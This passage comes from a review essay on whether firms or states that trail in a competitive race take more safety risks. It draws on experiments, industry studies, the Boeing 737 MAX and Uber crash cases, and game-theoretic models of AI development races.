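Laggards who were five or more points behind followed the theory 94% of the time. Those who persisted at smaller gaps rarely won, since players who started ahead won about 95% of their races. Some laggards seem to have learned this. In the longer races, which started from zero, laggards bought an average of 1.10 points a round when these races came first in the session, but only 0.59 after five shorter ones. In the shorter races, experience made almost no difference to how much laggards bought.

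The results of the two experiments may differ because luck played a larger role in Zizzo's race. There, money spent on research did not reliably produce progress, so a follower could hope that the leader would get stuck. In Kassab and Xie's race, every purchase produced a guaranteed number of points, and a laggard could catch up only if the leader bought less. Konrad's analysis of contests also predicts that laggards will be more discouraged when luck matters less. Kassab and Xie cite another experiment, by Aghion and colleagues in 2018, in which stronger product-market competition raised research spending by firms that were level and lowered it among laggards.

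### An AI race with a private risk

Players in these experiments could lose a contest or waste money, but they had no precautions to give up. Fernández Domingos and Han, by contrast, ran an AI race in which players could choose faster Unsafe development over Safe development. The researchers recruited participants online and asked each pair to imagine running companies that competed with each other for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

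In each round, choosing Unsafe instead of Safe moved a player half a step further and paid 1.4 units more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players shared the prize. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

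Even with a 90% maximum, a little unsafe play could be very profitable. Suppose a race lasts the expected nine rounds and both players always choose Safe. They tie, and each earns 59 units. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step but faces a 10% risk of a setback. Allowing for that risk, the player can expect to earn about 99 units, while the careful rival gets less than nine. The rival can restore the tie by also choosing Unsafe once.

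Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Players with a 10% maximum chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how the others had behaved.

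### What the position effect amounts to

After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns, including the effect of being ahead or behind. That effect is hard to interpret because progress in this race involved no luck. The gap in steps was always half the difference in how many times the two players had chosen Unsafe, so a player who was one step ahead had chosen it two more times than the rival.

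Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers. Under these rules, an outright winner must have done so, so the finding isn't evidence of how winning or losing affects people. But it does create a problem for the position effect, because if some people simply like to play Unsafe, they will tend to be ahead, and leaders will look more reckless than laggards even if having a lead doesn't change how anyone plays.

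To address this, the main statistical model controls for each player's first-round choice and what both players did in the previous round, as well as the maximum risk, attitude to risk, age, sex and nationality. Its coefficients measure changes in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. A negative coefficient on a player's lead means that players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often.

The coefficient for position is −0.296 (p = 0.048), but it applies only if both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficient rises by 0.466 (p = 0.011), which makes it positive. The table below shows the summed coefficients for each situation. Its last two columns apply to a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the two players were level.

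| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead (log-odds) | Chance of Unsafe, one step ahead | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% | 57% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% | 52% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | 54% | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% | 45% |

When both players have just chosen Safe and one is behind, it is because the other chose Unsafe more often in earlier rounds. The player who is behind then seems more likely than the leader to switch to Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again. They may have been trying to protect their lead, or they may have been people who usually chose Unsafe.

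Even the result after mutual Safe play is fragile. If the model leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In the model the researchers preregistered to test attitudes to risk, it is −0.286 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.064). If the main model uses a single position effect for all situations, the coefficient is slightly positive (0.065) and not significant.

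The claim in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore stronger than its evidence. Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time, so both players can have chosen Safe in at most about two-fifths of rounds. In the other situations, there is no clear sign in the study that laggards were the more dangerous players.

### Copying the rival

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice more reliably than position did. In the main model, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, that chance would rise to about 65% after the rival played Unsafe. The effect is positive and significant in all four versions of the main analysis that include it. It is weaker in the preregistered model (0.282, p = 0.057), which allows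 some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect habits a pair settled into.

Copying also makes sense given the prizes, since one unanswered Unsafe move is enough to lose a race that would otherwise end in a tie. Copying is hard to distinguish from a fear of falling behind, because each Unsafe move by a rival also puts a careful player half a step further back. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations, and that each player's choices depend on the whole history of the race.

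The researchers simulated a population of players who imitated successful strategies to see where copying might lead. Of the four strategies, one always chose Safe and one always chose Unsafe. The other two started with either Safe or Unsafe and then copied the rival's last move. When players had a strong tendency to imitate success, always choosing Unsafe did best with a 10% maximum risk. With a 60% maximum, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy. With a 90% maximum, it was to start Safe and then copy. The simulation broadly reproduced the differences between the three groups in the experiment, although none of the strategies depended directly on a player's position in the race.

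If people mainly copy each other, who drops a precaution first matters more than who is ahead. A leader who drops one could set off the same chain of responses as a laggard who does, and in this race the first player to do so became the leader. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though the effect is only marginally significant in the full model.

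### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test would assign head starts at random before the first round, so that players who started behind had done nothing to cause it. Kassab and Xie's races show that this is easy to arrange. Some head starts should be small and others large, because a laggard who can catch up with one or two Unsafe moves may behave quite differently from one who expects to lose regardless.

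The researchers would also have to preregister a test of the effect of position, including whether it depends on the previous round's moves, and recruit more players. If the true coefficient after mutual Safe play is about −0.3 and the data are as noisy as before, a study would need roughly 340 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, about twice as many as Fernández Domingos and Han had. The true effect may well be smaller, because researchers who explore many patterns tend to notice the ones that chance has exaggerated.

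Finally, in some pairs the disaster should hit both players, with each Unsafe choice adding to the risk that both lose their earnings. In the other pairs, an Unsafe choice would put only that player's earnings at risk. Comparing the two groups would show whether people who ignore a private risk when they are behind become more careful when the harm is shared.

A laggard's willingness to take risks would depend on what they had to lose. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the loser of a nine-round contest kept less than 17 units, while the winner's prize was 100, so the loser would have lost little in a disaster that struck both players. An experimenter could offer some pairs a second prize of 50 or 60 units and see whether their laggards choose Safe more often.

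## Whether trailing firms take more risk in research and in safety

Researchers cannot give companies a head start in an experiment, so they study firms through records kept for other purposes, such as product specifications, research budgets, company accounts and accident files. These records usually show what a firm spent or achieved, but seldom how uncertain its projects looked when managers chose them. Accident and injury records provide more evidence about precautions, but the best-known studies that use them compare financially strong and weak firms, not leaders and laggards.

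### Faster catch-up in disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. Lerner ranked firms by storage density, comparing each firm's best drive with the best in the industry that year, and measured whether a firm brought out a denser drive, how large the improvement was and how long it took.

According to Gilbert's review, *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, firms whose best disk drive had between 25% and 74% of the top density were the most innovative on all three measures. The leader was less likely than these firms to introduce a better drive, made smaller improvements and took longer to make them.

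This is evidence of faster catch-up, but it doesn't show that trailing firms tried harder, because the outcomes measure the drives they shipped and not the money they spent. It also doesn't show that they took more risks. Risk-taking should have made their progress more uneven than the leader's, with more large jumps and more failures, and a higher average rate of improvement doesn't measure that unevenness.

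Gilbert adds that it should be easier to climb a rung from halfway up a technological ladder than from the top, and that a firm with a long lead may keep it for a while without investing much. Luck also made the lead insecure. Each firm faced about 25 rivals, so if all had been equally capable and spent the same, each would have had only about a 4% chance of finishing first.

A successful firm may also hold back because a new product would take sales from its old one. Igami (2013) estimated a model of the disk-drive industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that this effect, known as cannibalisation, explains at least 51% of the delay between new entrants' innovations and those of established firms. The established firms moved late despite lower costs and strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals. An established firm isn't always the technological leader, but the finding suggests that a slow leader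 may be protecting its current profits rather than avoiding risk.

Later data from the same industry suggest the opposite. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, compared firms whose highest-capacity drive was above the median in the previous quarter with firms whose best drive was below it. Between 2005 and 2010, the firms above the median made larger average gains in capacity in all seven segments of the market. In desktop drives, for example, they added an average of 124 gigabytes a quarter, compared with 99 for the firms below the median.

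However, Wu measured gains in gigabytes, which favours firms that already make large drives. A firm that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 gigabytes adds more than one that goes from 500 to 580, even though the first has improved by 10% and the second by 16%. The gains also varied so much from quarter to quarter that none of the seven differences is clear on its own. Wu's figures are therefore only weak evidence against Lerner's. The industry had also changed, with only three manufacturers left by 2011.

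### Computers, drugs and near-simultaneous patents

Economists often cite Khanna's *Racing Behavior* (1995) as another example of catch-up, this time among makers of high-end computers. *Technological Races in Global Industries* (Gottinger, 2001) describes a similar pattern in high-technology industries, where firms that fall behind tend to speed up their innovation. Gottinger measures a firm's position by the gap between its best technology and the industry's best.

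A laggard that speeds up may be trying to leapfrog the leader or only to stay close to the frontier, which Gottinger calls frontier-sticking. A firm may settle for staying close if overtaking would cost too much, if regulation protects its home market, or if it can use what it learns in other products. Gottinger also notes that computer companies published much of their leading research, so laggards could see which approaches had worked. A laggard that copies a proven approach may catch up quickly while taking less risk than the leader did.

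Gottinger distinguishes between attempted and successful leapfrogging. Failed attempts may never reach customers, so a study of products on the market covers mainly the successes. It could therefore miss many of the gambles that the variance argument predicts.

Research budgets come closer to measuring effort. For *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) obtained confidential figures from ten large drug companies on individual research programmes over more than 17 years. They asked whether a company changed its spending when its rivals changed theirs, but didn't rank the companies by progress.

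In a later account of the work in *Racing to Invest*, Cockburn (1999) compares a patent race to the Klondike gold rush. News of a discovery should bring everyone running, and each nugget one digger finds should leave fewer for the rest. To identify when news arrived, the researchers looked for the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year. They measured success by important patents, counting only those a company filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan.

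Neither prediction held. A programme's budget depended almost entirely on its budget the year before. It had little or no connection with what rivals spent, once the researchers allowed for events that affected everyone. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself, probably because companies learned from each other's discoveries.

Drug research is also far from winner-take-all. Gilbert notes that nine companies patented ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, in the eight years after Squibb patented the first in 1977. But being early still helped, since the first two innovators, Squibb and Merck, had 90% of American sales in 1990.

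The study is therefore about effort, and it found no sign that companies match each other's spending. Cockburn points out that the discouragement effect could produce the same weak correlation, so the study can't rule it out. Gilbert also warns that the budgets may already reflect what each company expected its rivals to do. The data cover discovery but not clinical trials, where the companies may have competed differently.

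*Does Winning A Patent Race Lead To More Follow-On Innovation?* (2017) offers a cleaner comparison, between narrow winners and narrow losers who reached the patent office with the same idea at almost the same time. It uses regression discontinuity, the method of the half-time basketball studies. The winners did significantly more follow-on innovation. This fits the models in which a small lead grows, and it is harder to reconcile with a general tendency for the firm behind to speed up. But the winner also holds the patent, which may make follow-on work easier or more profitable. As in the other studies, the result doesn't show how risky each side's projects were.

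Differences in how far behind firms are may explain some of the disagreement. Gilbert describes work by Aghion and colleagues on British firms from 1987 to 1993, when foreign companies were entering many markets. Firms tended to respond by innovating more in industries that were keeping pace with American productivity growth, but not in lagging industries, where they sometimes innovated less. This resembles the discouragement effect, although the study compares whole industries with their American counterparts rather than comparing competitors within one race.

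### Why troubled firms have unsteady profits

In the early 1980s, the management scholar Edward Bowman found that companies with lower average profits also had more variable profits, a result now known as the Bowman paradox. It surprised economists, who expected investors to demand higher returns from riskier firms. One explanation, now familiar from aspiration theory, was that managers of troubled firms take risks to get back to an acceptable result. If so, the paradox would be the broadest evidence that companies gamble when they are doing badly.

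Less profitable firms can have more variable profits even if no manager takes a chance. Suppose two firms follow the same policy, earning 10% in a normal year and losing 40% in a rare bad one. Over ten years, one firm has no bad years and the other has one. The lucky firm averages 10% with no variation, while the unlucky firm averages 5% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A researcher might conclude that the weaker firm took more risk, although the two firms differed only in luck.

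The example works because the distribution of profits is skewed, with rare large losses and no large gains to balance them. In *The Risk-Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, Henkel shows that such skewness considerably affects the relationship Bowman measured, and offers a way to separate the true part of that relationship from the spurious part.

Weak firms may also suffer more from the same bad news. *Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?* examines 2,681 American firms from 1980 to 2010 and finds that negative economic shocks hurt the poorer performers in each industry more. It finds similar results for the 2008 financial crisis. This would make weak firms' profits less steady even if their managers had the same attitude to risk as other managers.

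Other researchers have tried to observe risk-taking more directly. Bromiley (1991), in *Testing a Causal Model of Corporate Risk Taking and Performance*, measured a firm's risk by how much financial analysts disagreed about its future earnings, and found that poor performance led to more risk, which then led to worse performance. But this measure has a similar weakness, because analysts also find it harder to predict the profits of a firm that is vulnerable to shocks. Greve (2003), in *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations*, found that Japanese shipbuilders tended to spend more on research when their results fell below their aspiration level. This is good evidence that aspiration levels affect research spending, but a larger budget means more effort, not necessarily more risk, since the money may go to quite safe projects.

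*Does managerial myopia explain Bowman's Paradox?* finds that risk and return rise together among successful firms and move in opposite directions among unsuccessful ones. Aspiration theory predicts this split, but it could also arise because weak firms are more fragile. According to *On the Relationship between Accounting Risk and Return* (2015), researchers still disagree about whether the overall relationship is negative, as Bowman found. His finding is therefore poor evidence that laggards gamble. Profits also measure a firm's financial health rather than its place in a race, so a profitable firm may be far behind its main rival.

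### Weak finances and accidents

A firm can save money by postponing maintenance, shortening training or replacing equipment later. These are safety cuts in the sense used so far, because the saving is immediate and fairly certain while the harm may never come. The evidence that weak firms make such cuts is better than the evidence that they choose long shots.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. Larger carriers may have maintained their standards through a bad year because they had enough cash or too much to lose from a damaged reputation. Rose needed three decades of data because accidents were too rare to learn much from any single airline's record.

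Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, had far more events to study, because injuries at work are common. They found that injury rates rose with a firm's debt and after unexpected falls in its cash flow, and dropped after unexpected gains. The cash-flow results matter most, because poor management could explain why a firm has both heavy debts and many injuries, but not why injuries become rarer when money arrives unexpectedly. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firms with higher injury rates were worth substantially less, so cutting safety may lose a firm more money than it saves.

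None of these measurements identifies a laggard, since a firm can lead its industry while deep in debt or trail it with plenty of cash. The pressures also differ. A firm short of money wants to spend less, whereas a firm behind in a race wants to finish sooner and may spend heavily to do so. A laggard with generous investors could afford every precaution and still decide it had no time for them. If falling behind eventually drains a firm's cash, Rose's and Cohn and Wardlaw's results do become relevant, because the firm is then short of money.

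### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul jet with more efficient engines. By the following summer it had more than a thousand orders. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, agreed to buy the Airbus. Boeing then decided to put new engines on its existing 737, which it called the 737 MAX.

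The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

In its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led the company to try to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing particularly wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new aircraft without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Drawing attention to MCAS as a new system would have made a training requirement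 more likely.

The committee also blamed Boeing for assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in MCAS, and for withholding important information from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. It also blamed the fact that some of the people who checked the aircraft for the regulator were Boeing employees. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. Indonesia's accident investigators did not list competition among the nine factors in the Lion Air crash, which included a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, missing maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency.

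Boeing is also an odd example of a desperate laggard. It was highly profitable, nearly equal to its one rival in large passenger jets, and behind mainly in offering a more efficient short-haul aircraft. It chose to update a familiar aircraft, which was quicker and more predictable than designing a new one, and cut back on safety while carrying out that plan. The case shows that a firm under pressure can avoid a technically risky project and still give up precautions. It also fits the effort models, in which pressure is greatest when competitors are close.

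### Uber's pursuit of Waymo

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was well behind Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. That month, *The New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo had reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted these interventions differently and drove on different roads, but the gap was clearly large.

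A message used as evidence in Waymo's 2017 lawsuit against Uber over stolen trade secrets shows how Uber's managers saw their position. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who left Google and then ran Uber's programme, took a winner-take-all view, telling chief executive Travis Kalanick that the work was a race in which second place was the first loser. However, the case concerned how Uber obtained its technology, not how it tested its cars. Both men had also lost their posts by the middle of 2017, well before the crash.

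The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the operators in each car from two to one.

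The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing inattention, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. The board did not list competition with Waymo as a cause. Competition may explain why Uber was in a hurry, but the board's findings would also fit a careless company with no rival.

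### Why two disasters cannot give a rate

Investigators read the internal messages of companies whose products have killed people, but rarely those of other companies. Yet most large engineering projects have rivals, deadlines and managers who worry about both. If 80% of all such projects, safe or unsafe, had messages about beating a competitor, two disasters chosen at random would both have them 64% of the time, even if competition had no effect on safety.

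To estimate the effect of trailing on safety, a researcher would need to know how many trailing firms kept their precautions and how many leaders dropped theirs. Boeing's competitor Airbus also fitted new engines to an old design, without a comparable disaster, but it started with a different aircraft, so the comparison does not prove that leaders are safer. Cases like Boeing and Uber are more useful for showing how pressure might affect a safety decision, for instance through a promise to a customer about training.

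### Following the same firms as they change places

The most informative data would cover the safety records of the same firms as they move ahead or fall behind. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between firms in management, products and working conditions. Researchers would also need each firm's yearly debt and cash flow to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being short of money.

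There would rarely be enough fatal accidents to show whether trailing firms take more risks with safety. If trailing firms had twice the accident rate of leading ones and both groups did the same amount of flying or driving, a study would need about 75 accidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate were 30% higher, it would need about 460. Injuries, near misses and breaches of safety rules are more common, so they would provide more data. Records of precautions, such as hours of testing and requests to skip a check, would be better still, because years can pass between a decision and the harm it causes. Boeing made its main choices about MCAS well before the first crash, so a study that compared accidents with a firm's position in the same year would not link the crash to Boeing's position when it made those choices.

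Tests should also use changes of position that come from outside the firm, since a firm may fall behind *because* it takes care. The long grounding of the 737 MAX could be one such test, as it gave Airbus an advantage that did not result from anything Airbus did that year. Near-simultaneous patent applications could provide many more. Researchers could link the narrow winners and losers to the injury records of their laboratories and factories, and check whether the losers became less safe in later years.

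## Models of AI races in which a disaster would hit everyone

The grounding of the 737 MAX hurt Boeing and helped its rival Airbus, but an AI system that escaped human control could ruin the company that built it and all its competitors. This weakens the argument that a laggard has little to lose, because second place may still be worth something and a shared disaster would destroy that value. How much this restrains the laggard depends largely on how bad it thinks second place would be.

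### A worked example

Suppose that winning is worth 0 to a competitor, a disaster −1, and losing to a rival −e. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, which is how bad a rival's victory is for the competitor relative to a shared disaster. A competitor with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e near 1 finds a rival's victory almost as bad as the disaster. Enmity can be high without any hatred if losing would greatly harm the competitor.

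Suppose that dropping a precaution raises a competitor's chance of winning from p to q and adds a 10% chance of disaster, whoever wins. The competitor's average payoff is −e(1 − p) if it keeps the precaution and −0.1 − 0.9e(1 − q) if it doesn't. The first laggard in the table has the same chances as the one in the earlier bell-curve example.

| Competitor | Enmity | Chance of winning (precaution kept → dropped) | Payoff if kept | Payoff if dropped | Largest added risk it would accept |
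|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 0.6 | 8% → 31% | −0.552 | −0.473 | 24% |
| Leader | 0.6 | 92% → 98% | −0.048 | −0.111 | 4% |
| Distant laggard | 0.6 | 1% → 5% | −0.594 | −0.613 | 6% |
| Laggard | 0.3 | 8% → 31% | −0.276 | −0.286 | 9% |

Only the laggard in the first row cuts precaution. The leader would gain little by cutting and could lose nearly everything. The distant laggard expects to lose anyway, so a disaster would leave it only about 0.4 worse off, but cutting would add just four percentage points to its chance of winning, which doesn't justify even that risk. When enmity falls to 0.3, the laggard in the first row also keeps its precaution, though by a small margin.

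These results assume that the rival is careful. Suppose the first laggard's cut lowers the leader's chance of winning to 69%, and a matching cut by the leader, with its own 10% risk of disaster, would restore it to 92%. The leader is then better off cutting too (−0.229 instead of −0.267). Both competitors end up worse off than if neither had cut, and a laggard that foresaw this response would have gained nothing by cutting first. Predicting who cuts therefore requires finding an equilibrium.

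### A runner-up that makes the winner dangerous

Much of the later work draws on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are those of the worked example with 1 added to each, so a team's own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − e and a disaster 0.

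Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − Δ, so winning this way is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

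The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it sets its safety at the gap divided by enmity (Δ/e), or at 1 if the gap is larger than enmity. With enmity at 0.6, a gap of 0.6 or more allows complete safety, a gap of 0.3 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.1 leaves an 83% chance. If enmity were 0.3, a gap of 0.3 would be enough for complete safety.

In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the leader always wins, so only the leader can cause a disaster directly. But the runner-up's temptation to overtake determines how much risk the leader has to take. The runner-up is much less careful than the leader when enmity, e, is high, because its safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. At a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 50% and the runner-up chooses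 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues then average the chance of disaster over all possible gaps in capability. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, and each knows the other's, the average is 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5. With five teams and enmity of 1, it is 83%, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams drawn alone.

The results change if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), so weaker teams cut safety more. But the stronger team still wins, so the winner's safety level is low only if both teams are weak. The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability.

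### What rivals do when they learn the gap

In that model, even the slightest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a race between two states in which luck also matters. The odds of winning depend on the difference in the states' scores and on a decisiveness parameter, which sets how much that difference matters. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning if the parameter is 5, and 88% if it is 10.

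When states learn how far apart they are, those with a wide gap between them cut safety less, because a cut would rarely change who wins, while those that discover they are close cut it heavily. The overall effect depends on decisiveness. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, openness about capabilities reduces the average risk if the decisiveness parameter is below about 6 and increases it above that. Openness therefore tends to help early in a technology's development, when luck still matters a lot, and may do harm near the end.

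Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a leader can act like a laggard if it misjudges its position. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a count of missiles measures effort, not precautions.

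They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, because real programmes run risky tests long before anyone wins. If the loser's safety counts as well, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and can no longer fully protect itself by being careful. For example, if enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its capability, and both states' precautions count equally, then each chooses a safety level 55% as high as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless precautions were already complete).

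### A capable laggard facing a hated rival

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time in which either side can cause the disaster. Two states each want to be the first to deploy a powerful technology successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, visible to both, and a fixed chance of moving up a level after every period.

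In each period a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology up to its own level of knowledge. A state at level 1 has only a simple version. A state at level 2 can deploy an advanced version or a simple one that it understands well. The chance of disaster is δ₀ when a state deploys at the limit of its knowledge and falls to δ₁ when it deploys one level below. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, which is more likely with the simple version. If both states deploy, the more powerful version goes first, with ties broken at random. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

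The payoffs are again 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. A laggard at level 1 therefore has three unattractive options: wait and hope to catch up, let the leader win, or deploy something it barely understands.

The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how well the simple version works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose δ₀ is 20%, δ₁ is 2%, the advanced version fails harmlessly 30% of the time, and learning is so slow that the race usually ends before anyone reaches a new level. The model can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues concentrate on the one with the least risk. Solving for it gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

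| Enmity | How often the simple version fails harmlessly | Laggard one level behind | Laggard has caught up at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 8% | 29% |

When enmity is 0.3, the laggard stays out and the leader deploys the simple version carefully. When enmity is 0.6, the laggard deploys, and the leader switches to its advanced version, which goes first and may end the race before the laggard can act. About 24 percentage points of the 31% chance of disaster come from the leader and only 7 from the laggard, so the laggard's recklessness adds to the risk mainly by making the leader reckless too.

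If this laggard catches up, the danger nearly disappears. The laggard can deploy the simple version with a 2% risk instead of 20%, and the leader no longer needs to take such a large risk to stop it. In the last row, the laggard's technology is too poor to be worth trying, so it stays out until it catches up. The simple version rarely works, so both states then use the advanced one, and the risk rises.

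Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds if δ₁ is low, δ₀ is intermediate and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the simple version does *not* fail harmlessly. If this product is high, the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie, and if it is moderate, the reverse is true. If it is no more than 2δ₁, nobody deploys before mastering the technology.

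That last threshold is easy to explain when learning is slow. If two level states wait, each has an equal chance of mastering the technology first, so each loses e/2 on average by waiting. A state that keeps trying the simple version alone will eventually win or cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is δ₁ divided by the chance that an attempt ends in a win or a disaster. Trying is worthwhile only if this is less than e/2. With the numbers in the first row, it is worthwhile if enmity exceeds 0.08.

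In the model, a safer technology can also make a race more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.3, if deploying at the limit of its knowledge carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state deploys while there is a gap. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. A small improvement in safety can therefore lead states to deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone. Greater enmity never reduces the overall risk in the safest equilibrium.

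Stafford and colleagues report that their main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. In that version of the model, the laggard still has the same reason to gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, but the leader has one less reason to respond with haste of its own, since it no longer needs to prevent an accident by its rival.

The states in this model never give up, because research costs them nothing and they learn at a fixed pace. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a laggard could give up, both effort and corner-cutting would be greatest when it was close to doing so, because a small advantage could then decide the race. That would resemble the model of gambling and quitting, in which a leader that is far enough ahead gambles to drive its rival out.

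### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to pause the development of superintelligent AI or race. Pausing makes a state's eventual system completely safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The gap in capability between the states determines which would probably win if both made the same choice. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the safety of the winner's system matters.

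Four outcomes are possible:

- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause.
- **Preemption.** Both states race.
- **Trust.** Each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Converting their formulas to the enmity scale makes the model easier to compare with the others. The table uses their case with little uncertainty about the technology and no reward for the loser. If both states make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning with a gap of 0.2 and a more than 99% chance with a gap of 0.5.

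| Gap | Both pause | Trust | Only the laggard races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enmity below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.39 | Never | Above 0.39 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.22 | Never | 0.22 to 0.43 | Above 0.43 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.19 | Never | Above 0.19 | Never |

A leader that is far enough ahead can pause even if its rival does not. Pausing slows the leader down, which gives the laggard a better chance of winning if it races. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard races while the leader pauses at moderate levels of enmity. With a gap of 0.5, this happens at almost any level, even though racing raises the laggard's chance of winning only from 0.7% to 2.9%.

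The distant laggard in the worked example had a similar chance of catching up but kept its precautions. The laggard races here because its recklessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins. Racing adds a catastrophe risk of 15% of 2.9%, or about 0.4%, so even a small improvement in its chances is worth the danger. If the 10% risk in the worked example applied only when the competitor that cut precautions won, the distant laggard would cut them, and so would the first laggard at an enmity of 0.3. The leader would still keep its precautions.

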